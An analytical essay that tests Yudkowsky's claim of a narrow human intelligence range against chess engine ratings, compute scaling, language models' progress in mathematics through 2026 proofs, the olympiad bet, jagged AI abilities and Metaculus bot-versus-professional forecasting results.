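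Programs crossed the human range much faster in image classification, partly because that range is short. Five untrained people recruited by AI Impacts got a median of 19% of the pictures wrong. The better of two trained annotators got 5.1% wrong, so errors fall less than fourfold across the whole range. Beginners are already close to the top because they have a lifetime's practice at recognising things, and hardly anybody trains for years at sorting photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. If ImageNet had professionals, as chess does, the top of the range would probably be higher and programs would have taken longer to cross it.

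The other reason is that programs entered the human range just as progress sped up, after at least 14 years below it. In 2010 and 2011 every team in the contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. Then a neural network called AlexNet reduced the error to about 16%, and researchers rushed to improve on a method that was still new. Three years is still much longer than the month or so that Yudkowsky had in mind, but it shows that the narrow-range claim can be fairly close to the truth for a task that nearly everyone does well.

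### The human range in Elo points

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a player is D points ahead of an opponent, and a win counts as one point and a draw as half, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

If a player's Elo rating is D higher than the opponent's, the player's expected ratio of points won to points lost is 10^(D/400). A rating lead of 200 means about three points won for each one lost, and a lead of 400 means ten.

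Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is 2,082 rating points above a beginner's 800. By the Elo formula, he should therefore score about 160,000 points for every one the beginner scores against him (10^(2,082/400)). The average player's rating of 1500 and the professional level of 2200 divide the gap into three nearly equal parts, each of which multiplies the odds by 50 or more.

Nobody has played enough games to check the 160,000 figure. It comes from ranking players on a ladder, taking the odds between those who do play each other, and multiplying those odds together. This works only if skill is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where transitivity fails and Elo ratings carry no information. The paper also points out that Elo ratings are only relative, so the ratio of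 two ratings is meaningless, as it is for IQ scores.

By chess ratings, the human range is about two and a half times as wide as the gap between the best human and the best program, whereas in Yudkowsky's drawing the gap is wider. Carlsen was still first in the world in December 2026, with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). CCRL, a group that tests chess programs, rated the leading one, Stockfish, at about 3650 in November. That is 846 points more than Carlsen, or odds of 130 to 1 in Stockfish's favor.

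The comparison is rough, because engines get their ratings from games against other engines, and each group of testers has its own pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points in one table and 3829 in another, both for variants of chess in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. The independent tester Pohl (2026), who uses ordinary chess, rates the same engine at 3875. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks that no realistic human rating exists for players so far above humans. He also sets the level of the whole list by fixing the newest release, Stockfish 19, at 3905. If we read 3905 as a human rating anyway, the lead over Carlsen grows to 1,101 points, which is still only about half the human range.

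Draws also make the lead look smaller than it is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match in which DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 points. Pohl chose his openings to prevent draws, yet 63% of his games end in draws. In the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Ed Schröder recalculated a list of engine ratings without the draws, and Stockfish 13 came out at 4098. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which counts draws, gives it a rating of 3547.

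Part of this compression reflects a real limit. Chess players generally believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, even a perfect player can't often beat a very strong one, however much better it understands the game. In draughts, researchers proved in 2007 that both sides can force a draw, only 13 years after programs reached the champion's level. Go games normally have a winner, and the machines' lead there is larger. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero at 5135 points and the human champion, Shin Jinseo, at 3800, which implies odds of about 2,000 to 1 in the program's favor. The room for improvement above the best human therefore differs from game to game. In chess, even if draws had hidden half of it, it would still be smaller than the human range.

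### The computing power behind each gain

Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and hardware of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs improved by an average of 37.6 points a year. At that pace, crossing the human range from 800 to 2882 takes 55 years, close to the 49 that AI Impacts found from the two ends of the range alone. The computing power that the programs used grew by 38% a year, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points. The Deep Blue team had expected 200 when planning its machine. At 242 points per tenfold increase, crossing the human range takes 8.6 such increases, or about 400 million times the original computing power. In Go the gain was almost the same, at 246 points for each tenfold increase.

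Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation between chess programs in these data, and for 49% in Go. The chess figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers were improving the software in the same years and a simple comparison of ratings with computing power can't separate the two. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* keeps the software fixed and estimates how strong Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, would have been on older machines. On a home computer from 1997, it would have played at Kasparov's level, which home programs actually reached only in about 2006. This suggests that two decades of better programming raised playing strength about as much as roughly ten years of better hardware.

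For the same test, he had the engine play a copy of itself with half the thinking time, then had that copy play another with half of its time, and so on. When Stockfish went from examining 17.5 million positions per move to 1.1 million, a sixteenfold reduction, its rating fell by 97 points. Another sixteenfold reduction, from 68,000 positions to 4,300, lowered its rating by 899 points, from 2802 to 1903. The same increase in computing power therefore added about nine times as many points inside the human range as above it. Draws must explain some of the difference, and another engine, Houdini 3, levelled off later, so the exact figures apply only to Stockfish.

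Whether such returns count as steep depends on the unit. In Elo points they are flat at best, because each further 242 points requires ten times as much computing as the last. In terms of odds, a tenfold advantage in computing power multiplies the ratio of game points won to game points lost by 10^(242/400), or about four. A program with that advantage takes 80% of the game points, and one with a hundredfold advantage takes 94%, so a larger advantage can add little to its score.

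Jones measured a better return in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Each tenfold increase in training added about 500 rating points, so a program with twice its opponent's computing power won roughly two games in three. Jones noticed the same result in a simple contest where each player draws one random number per unit of computing power and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) that ratings also rise with the logarithm of computing power in Connect Four and Pentago.

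None of these results looks like a small advantage becoming an overwhelming one. At Jones's rate, the odds of winning grow only slightly faster than computing power, and in chess and Go they grow more slowly. Programs improved steadily for fifty years because hardware was improving exponentially, and an AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would not have that help. However, computing power is only a stand-in for intelligence, and a better method can add hundreds of points to a program's rating without new hardware.

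### Development time and training time

AlphaZero passed through the human range in chess in less than an afternoon. Silver and colleagues gave it the rules but no human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, while its neural network learned to predict the winner and the moves its own search would favor. After four hours it was better than Stockfish, which was already far above any human. It took less than two hours to pass the champion program in shogi, or Japanese chess, and eight hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Korean Go master Lee Sedol. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had needed 36 hours to pass that version, which DeepMind had trained for several months, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

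AlphaGo also improved very quickly. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee, one of the best players in history, four games to one. Lee had predicted that he would win easily. DeepMind later rated the March version about 600 points above the October version, which means odds of roughly thirty to one in its favor. Thompson and colleagues estimate that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s, so if the two scales are comparable, AlphaGo made about seven years' progress in five months. Anybody who judged the program by its games against Fan Hui would have been surprised in the way Yudkowsky had described.

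Development time is how long the best program in existence takes to go from beginner to champion level. Training time is how long a single program takes to do so once its designers know how to build it. In chess, development time was about 49 years and training time was at most four hours.

Development time is the right measure for testing the narrow-range claim, because the claim is a forecast of how long AI developers will take to get through the human range. Chess developers spent their careers working on programs within that range. AlphaZero climbed through it rapidly in 2017, but engines had already been ahead of people for over a decade, so its climb changed nobody's view of whether machines could win at chess.

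Training time also reflects the laboratory's resources more than the width of the human range. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do what they did in four hours. In those four hours AlphaZero played about 19 million games, a hundred times as many as a person could finish by playing ten a day for fifty years. The four hours also exclude all the earlier research, including the method of searching through moves that transformed computer Go in 2006.

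Training time would be the right measure in two situations, though. The first is when a laboratory applies a method that already works to a task that no one has yet given to a machine. The first program the world sees may then be superhuman, because the weaker versions existed only for an hour or two inside a data centre. The second is when an AI does the research itself. A seed AI that invented its own successors to AlphaZero could, in principle, compress decades of development into a few training runs, which could take weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky expected in 2008. But that speed would come from recursive self-improvement, and it would be just as great if the village idiot and Einstein were far apart in intelligence.

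### Board games and general ability

A defender of the narrow-range claim can answer that Yudkowsky's scale measures general intelligence, and that a chess engine isn't on it. Stockfish can't read a sentence or find its way across a room, and by that standard the program that overtook Kasparov was still well below the mouse. This reply is fair, but the defender then has to say what would place a machine on the scale, and the forecast stays untested until somebody builds a machine with general abilities.

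The human range in chess also reflects a great deal of learning. A beginner rated 800 may be a clever person who took up the game last week. The 2,082-point gap between beginner and champion therefore overstates how much people differ in native ability. It is still the right measure of what programmers had to achieve, because a machine needs the champion's knowledge as much as the talent.

Games are also unusual in having exact rules and clear results, and a computer can play millions of them quickly and cheaply. A machine that had to learn surgery or run a business by trial and error would have to wait for each result, and some of its mistakes would cause harm or lose money. AlphaZero's training time is therefore a poor guide to tasks outside a simulator. The long development times of earlier programs, on the other hand, may overstate how long other tasks will take. The engines that crossed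 the human range in chess depended on rules and weights that experts had tuned for that one game, so each new task meant starting again. A system that carries what it has learned from one task to the next might cross the human range in many tasks at once.

Chess also offers a small test of how far ability can make up for a lack of resources. The blog post *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* gives Stockfish 17 a rating of 3640. The blogger is rated about 1300, and the 2,340-point difference is larger than the whole human range and implies odds of about 700,000 to 1. Yet he has beaten a modern version of Stockfish when it started without its queen. He thinks Carlsen, who is much weaker than the engine, would still beat him without a queen, because a human would adapt to the handicap, while Stockfish plays as it would in a regular game. He also suspects that an engine trained to play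 from behind would crush him. If he is right, Stockfish lost less because it lacked a queen than because its skill was fitted to even games.

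## Language models in mathematics, from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and a single model can write code, translate a letter and attempt a proof. It therefore fits Yudkowsky's scale of general intelligence better than a chess engine does. The progress of language models is easiest to date in mathematics, where people have long tested one another on problems ranging from school exercises to ones that nobody could solve.

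### From five-digit sums to open problems

In 2020 OpenAI tested its model GPT-3 on arithmetic. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly, but got three-digit sums right only about 80% of the time and five-digit sums about 10% of the time. A year later OpenAI collected word problems that a bright twelve-year-old could do. A version of GPT-3 given extra training on such problems solved about a third of them.

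Also in 2021, researchers at Berkeley gathered 12,500 harder problems from American school competitions. The best models solved about 7% of them. The researchers gave a sample to a doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics, and the student scored 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school pupils, scored 90%. Google's Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist in September 2024 with about 95%. Going from the student's level to the medallist's took a little over two years. (Two people are a thin sample of humanity, and later models may have met some of the problems in their training data.)

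GPT-4 came out between those two models, in March 2023. It solved 92% of the word problems, but scored 30 out of 150 on a competition for pupils up to about age sixteen, less than the 37.5 points given for a blank answer sheet. The improvement in o1 came from training it to reason at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems in a harder competition, a qualifying round for the American olympiad team, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%.

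In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved all but the sixth and hardest problem at that year's IMO within the contestants' time limit. Each scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants also won.

The results after that were mostly in research:

- **November 2025.** Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians published their trials of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of these results with some months of work.
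- **20 May 2026.** An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model with no special training or prompting for geometry.
- **June 2026.** The best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.
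- **July 2026.** AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials can be reversed. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, covered the reaction.
- **September 2026.** An OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts this as only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.
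- **6 October 2026.** OpenAI released 377 proofs at once, an event that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* called a "deluge".
- **20 November 2026.** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with its model Claude.
- **4 December 2026.** An OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function lies on a single line, apart from some trivial cases. The function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. By October, AI had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros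 are at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Human experts worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

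The Poincaré result is that a four-dimensional space can match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI's model found two proofs. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the one formalized in Lean establishes a single such exotic sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture, while the accompanying papers extend the result to infinitely many. The proof not formalized in Lean uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues before leaving research. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted by the result and invited readers to check it with their own AIs.

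### How long the crossing took

The human range in mathematics runs from a person who struggles with school problems to the best mathematicians. For language models, the start of this range is harder to place than the end. GPT-3 could do some arithmetic but few word problems. GPT-4 could do nearly all the word problems but failed at competitions. Yudkowsky places the village idiot later still, at either GPT-4o or o1. In the last column below, AI's history begins in October 1950, when Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".

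| Starting point | Release | Time to olympiad gold | Time to the Riemann proof | Share of AI's history to the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 5 years 2 months | 6 years 6 months | 8.5% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 years 4 months | 3 years 8 months | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 6 months | 3.3% |
| o1 (preview) | September 2024 | 10 months | 2 years 2 months | 2.9% |

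The shortest of these crossing times to the Riemann proof is 114 weeks. That rules out both "weeks or hours" and the month or so that Yudkowsky had suggested for the climb from village idiot to Einstein. In 2015 Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. AI has now proved the hypothesis, but it took years.

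But AI also crossed the human range far faster in mathematics than in chess, where it took about 49 years. Alexander's FAQ gave two figures for how long AI would take to go from village idiot to Einstein: seventy years on the everyday scale and five on the evolutionary one. The evolutionary figure was much closer for mathematics. People who thought the human range was wide, and therefore expected decades of slow improvement within it, were off by roughly a factor of ten in this subject.

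How long AI took to cross the human range in mathematics depends on the starting date. A sceptic could count from 1956, when a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous textbook of logic. That puts seventy years between the first machine proofs and the Riemann proof. But the Logic Theorist couldn't have read a school word problem, and its successors led to specialised tools rather than to Claude. Counting from 1956 measures how long it took to find the right method, while counting from 2020 or later measures how fast that method went from weak to strong. The forecast of a sudden takeoff depends mostly on how fast the method improved, because the forecast is that an AI with roughly human abilities will not stay at that level for long.

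The end date is debatable too, because Alpöge did more than type in the question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast between the months of expert-guided work behind that proof and OpenAI's 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge also says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof is therefore the work of a team. If the end date requires machines to work without expert guidance, it might be October or December 2026 instead, which would change the figures in the table by a few weeks.

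A more serious doubt is that the best mathematicians may do more than prove theorems. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something people can share and understand, and deny that AI has supplied one. Alpöge released no paper, and written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The lack of understanding is a loss to mathematics, but it doesn't change the crossing time for finding correct proofs. The crossing time for explaining them, or for choosing good questions and building new theories, is a separate matter. The quasi-Riemann proof suggests that some machine proofs can teach people something.

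The models' pace through the human range was uneven. They took 28 months to get from GPT-4 to olympiad gold, and another 16 to get from there to the Riemann proof. A gold medallist is a very talented teenager who still needs a degree, a doctorate and perhaps twenty years of research to reach the top of the profession, if they ever do. Measured by the years people need, the models covered the longer part of the human range in less time. Claude went from failing at the Riemann hypothesis to proving it, with Alpöge's help, in about three months. If any part of this history resembles the sudden rise in Yudkowsky's picture, it is 2026, though newspaper readers would have had warning from May onwards.

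### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky had made a public forecast about part of this progress. In November 2021 he debated takeoff speeds with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training models from human feedback and who expected AI to advance more smoothly. They looked for a question they disagreed on and chose whether an AI would be able to win an IMO gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the contestants' time limit.

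Christiano gave an AI winning gold a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They bet credibility, not money. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano (16 ÷ 8), which is one bit of evidence. If no AI won, Christiano would gain a factor of only 1.1 (92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

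Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper under the same conditions. He considered this a better test than the medal. Some olympiad problems, especially in geometry and inequalities, can be solved by mechanical methods that no contestant has time for, and with four contests to choose from, an AI might get a paper that happened to suit it. One commenter who had set olympiad problems thought the gap between the two forecasts should be even wider.

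The gold medals came in July 2025, in the last of the four years, and Yudkowsky won. Christiano was right about the hardest problem in 2025, since both models missed it. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved 2024's hardest problem, but it needed days of computing.

The result of the bet is modest evidence about takeoff. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and by their own scoring the result should double the weight an observer gives to Yudkowsky's view. It counts against the expectation that progress would be too slow for an olympiad gold by the end of 2025. It is not evidence about whether the rise from idiot to Einstein takes a month, because a gold medal in the fourth year is compatible with either answer.

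### Yudkowsky's concession

Later in 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the "tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein" was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance, at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he said that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered on the subject, and that the distance was "less than 7%" of AI's 75-year journey. He added that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

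He did not show his arithmetic, but 7% of 75 years is about five years, which is the time from GPT-3 in 2020 to 2025. If he dated the village idiot to GPT-4o instead, the share would be under 2%.

This is a fairly good defence of the drawing. The drawing shows proportions along a line, and if AI spent most of its history below the village idiot, a crossing of a few years looks short beside that history. In chess, by contrast, the crossing took up 49 of the 56 years between 1950 and 2006. But Yudkowsky's figure covered only the part of the crossing completed so far, since nobody in 2025 thought that AI had reached Einstein's level. Extending it to the Riemann proof gives 8.5% if the crossing starts at GPT-3, or about 3% from the starting points he preferred, and both figures apply only to mathematics.

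The percentage also doesn't support the original forecast, which was in months. A developer or a government that wants to know how much warning it will get needs the number of months, not the fraction of time since 1950, because two years would be enough to pass a law or build a laboratory but a month would not.

The exchange set off a long discussion among AI safety researchers about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Adam Scholl was puzzled, because he had always thought the point of the drawing was the vast space above Einstein, on which recent models had no bearing. The critic who had started the discussion began to apologise for misreading the concession, but Yudkowsky said the critic had read him correctly. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about the crossing time, or "how long it would take" to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He had not been thinking of headroom, the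 space above Einstein, and conceded nothing about it.

Some participants thought even the concession went too far. One said that if going from village idiot to beyond Einstein took another ten years and two theoretical breakthroughs, the curve would still be close to vertical. Another, who had worked at MIRI, answered that ten years is short on a cosmic scale but the claim had been much stronger at the time. As this participant remembered it, an AI that was almost incapable of intellectual work would become able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months, and many of MIRI's other predictions made sense only on that assumption.

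The most successful forecast in the discussion came from someone who asked whether it was too soon to call the drawing a mistake. This person argued that the best models had barely reasoned until late 2024, that two of them had olympiad golds eight months later, and that models might reach Einstein's level "within a couple years". Models reached that level in mathematics in about fifteen months.

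### Why the crossing wasn't faster

Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that the pace was peculiar to language models and revealed little about intelligence. Developers train a model to imitate human writing, and the internet supplies so much ordinary writing that a single training run takes the model from nothing to the level of an ordinary person. There is far less writing by geniuses, and no one has a quick way to make more, so progress beyond that level is very slow. Training by trial and error can take a model further, but Ruthenis thought it less efficient and less general. On this view, the gap between a dull and a brilliant mind could still be tiny, and progress slows because the model has too little brilliant writing to imitate.

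Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that no such slowdown was visible. He said measures of model capability had risen smoothly, and if anything faster, since developers stopped relying mainly on imitation. Ruthenis answered that this missed the point, because the old forecast had a single training process taking an AI from nothing to beyond Einstein, whereas real developers had to invent each further improvement by hand.

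The results of 2026 support Greenblatt on the main question. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate, and progress in mathematics sped up as the models passed the level of most people who write about it. Ruthenis's explanation survives in a weaker form, since a shortage of good examples may still hold models back in areas without an automatic checker, such as political judgement or literary taste. In mathematics, developers can use Lean to reward a model for correct proofs without asking a person to judge each one. Ruthenis was also right about how improvement happened, which was through a succession of new models over several years. AlphaZero's four hours of improvement at chess are still closer to what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

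Another participant suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a lot of one can make up for a lack of the other. Models are trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, including many worked examples of how to solve problems. But they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, which is a form of low intelligence. On this view, adding knowledge raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would, so models have moved slowly through the human range by gaining knowledge alone, and a small difference in the brain could still produce a large difference in intelligence between people.

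This explanation has some support. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed, in a report that Torres cites, that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. No single mathematician knows all of that in working detail, so a model with moderate insight and complete command of the literature might see connections that a more insightful person would miss. The length of the proof also supports this explanation. Yet thousands of number theorists had access to the same literature, together they knew all of it, and they had not found the proof. The Lean communities also look forward to learning "the new ideas" in it, which suggests that it needed more than existing knowledge. If knowledge alone can produce such a proof, distinguishing it from intelligence is much less useful for forecasting. The participant who proposed the distinction partly conceded this, wondering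 whether intelligence may simply be knowledge of how to solve problems. To predict when AI will outdo the best scientists, forecasters have to track its performance, whether that comes from knowledge or intelligence.

The last explanation is that the drawing was about a different kind of AI. Ruthenis still expected a rapid rise from idiot to Einstein, but only once somebody builds a machine that thinks as people do, and he doubted that language models qualify. Others challenged anyone to show that current systems had even reached the level of the village idiot. No result from a language model could refute this defence, including the results of 2026. But a defender who uses it can no longer cite the speed of recent progress as evidence for the narrow-range claim, and has to explain why a machine that settles the most famous problem in mathematics is not yet on the scale. Yudkowsky could have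 used this defence in 2025 but chose to concede.

The plain reading explains the speed of progress in 2026 more simply than any of the three explanations does. On that reading, people differ a great deal in mathematical performance, AI took some years to cross that range, and progress sped up as money, computing power and better methods accumulated. The narrow-range claim was badly wrong about how many weeks the crossing would take, but roughly right that it would be brief by historical standards.

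### Jagged abilities

The comparison so far has covered only mathematics, but Yudkowsky's line ranks whole minds, and the models that prove theorems are much worse at other things. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that no such line exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. Anyone can combine a system's results into one number, but another equally reasonable formula will give a very different number.

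Suppose, for example, that a model scores 100 in algebra and 40 in reading pictures, while a person scores 60 and 95. The model scores higher overall, 82 to 70.5, if algebra counts for 70% of the total, but the person scores higher, 84.5 to 58, if reading pictures counts for 70%. Neither weighting is wrong, so which of them is more intelligent depends on what the intelligence is for.

The problem is milder among people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and most reasonable weightings put Einstein above the village idiot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that IQ tests may track a wider set of abilities in humans, but they deny that the pattern carries over to other species or to machines. If they are right, the human part of Yudkowsky's line may be sound, but the mouse and the superintelligence have no definite position on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also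 point out that the idea of intelligence growing exponentially relies on the same line, since only a quantity can grow exponentially.

They call AI a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would show. The usual term is "jagged abilities", meaning that a system is far above people on some tasks and below them on closely related ones. The blog post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401, though the same model could write code and speak dozens of languages.

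Google researchers have since measured such failures systematically. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts, some with pictures, that are easy to explain and easy for a person to solve. In one, the model is given a picture of a group of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so that one lucky answer isn't enough for a model to pass.

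The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

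These numbers are less damning for the best models than they first appear. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴), so a score in the eighties is roughly what a small, steady error rate produces. People also make slips. Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts partly because failure on them would be surprising, and a test built from a system's likely weak spots will make it look weaker than a random sample of easy tasks would. Still, leading models could not count mugs reliably in the same week that the Lean communities certified the Riemann proof.

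Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it, and that brilliance at one kind of task doesn't show that a system is brilliant at others. The Riemann proof places AI at or above the top of the human range in finding proofs, but it doesn't place AI above Einstein in general.

The best defense of the single line came from a commenter on the blog post. The commenter agreed that current abilities are uneven and that one number describes them poorly, but argued that if AI goes from worse than people at almost everything to better than people at almost everything in under five years, the line is good enough to show what happened. This argument is sound, because a system that beats a person at every task gets the higher total under any weighting. The choice of weights matters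 only while each side is better at some tasks, and the crossing time for general intelligence is then the length of that mixed period.

How long the period lasts depends heavily on how "almost" is interpreted. Computers have been better than people at arithmetic since the 1940s, so on the strictest reading the period began before the term "AI" existed and is still going on. If it began with GPT-4, the first model to do passably across a wide range of school subjects, the commenter's five years run until March 2028. Some particular weaknesses have disappeared quickly, which supports the commenter's view. OpenAI released o3 the day after another writer published examples of surprising failures in language models. A reader of the blog post reported that o3 did much better on those examples than earlier models, and also got the 269 words exactly right. Vision has improved more slowly, and reliable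 work over long periods, which the exam's short questions don't test, may take longer still.

The mixed period also reduces the surprise that Yudkowsky expected, because observers have years to watch a jagged system win olympiad medals and miscount words, though this evidence is hard to interpret. They can still be surprised if they underrate the system because of its silliest errors or, having seen its proofs, trust it with tasks that it can't yet do.

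## Forecasting contests between programs and professionals

Forecasting is a cleaner contest between AI and people than most exams, because a language model's training data may include school or olympiad problems but can't include the answers to questions about next month's news. Forecasting also bears on the claim that returns to intelligence are steep, because prediction is one way intelligence could become power. Anyone who plans a business, a war or a coup has to predict what each step will lead to.

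### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

On the day before the US Senate election in Iowa in November 2026, the prediction market Polymarket gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 43% chance of winning. Superforecasters, the name for people with the best records in tournaments organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave Turek 52%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32. One race can't settle which probability was better, since both were close to a coin toss. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026)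 gives averages over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market, counting an undecided race in Alaska for the Democrat. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.)

The forecasting website Metaculus uses logarithms to compare bots, which are programs built around language models, with its Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is

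S = 100 × ln(p_bots ÷ p_Pros),

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave it 73% and the bots 60%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 72.8%, they score about −0.3.

### Bots against Pros

Each season, ten Pros answer roughly a third of the bots' questions, and the bots can't see their answers. In spring 2026 the questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score in every comparison so far:

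| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The gap between the bots and the Pros fell from 20 points to 0.26 in little over a year. The first four seasons showed no such trend, and if anything the bots fell further behind. The improvement may have been more gradual than it looks, because Metaculus published no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025 and the earlier scores are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from 11 to 29).

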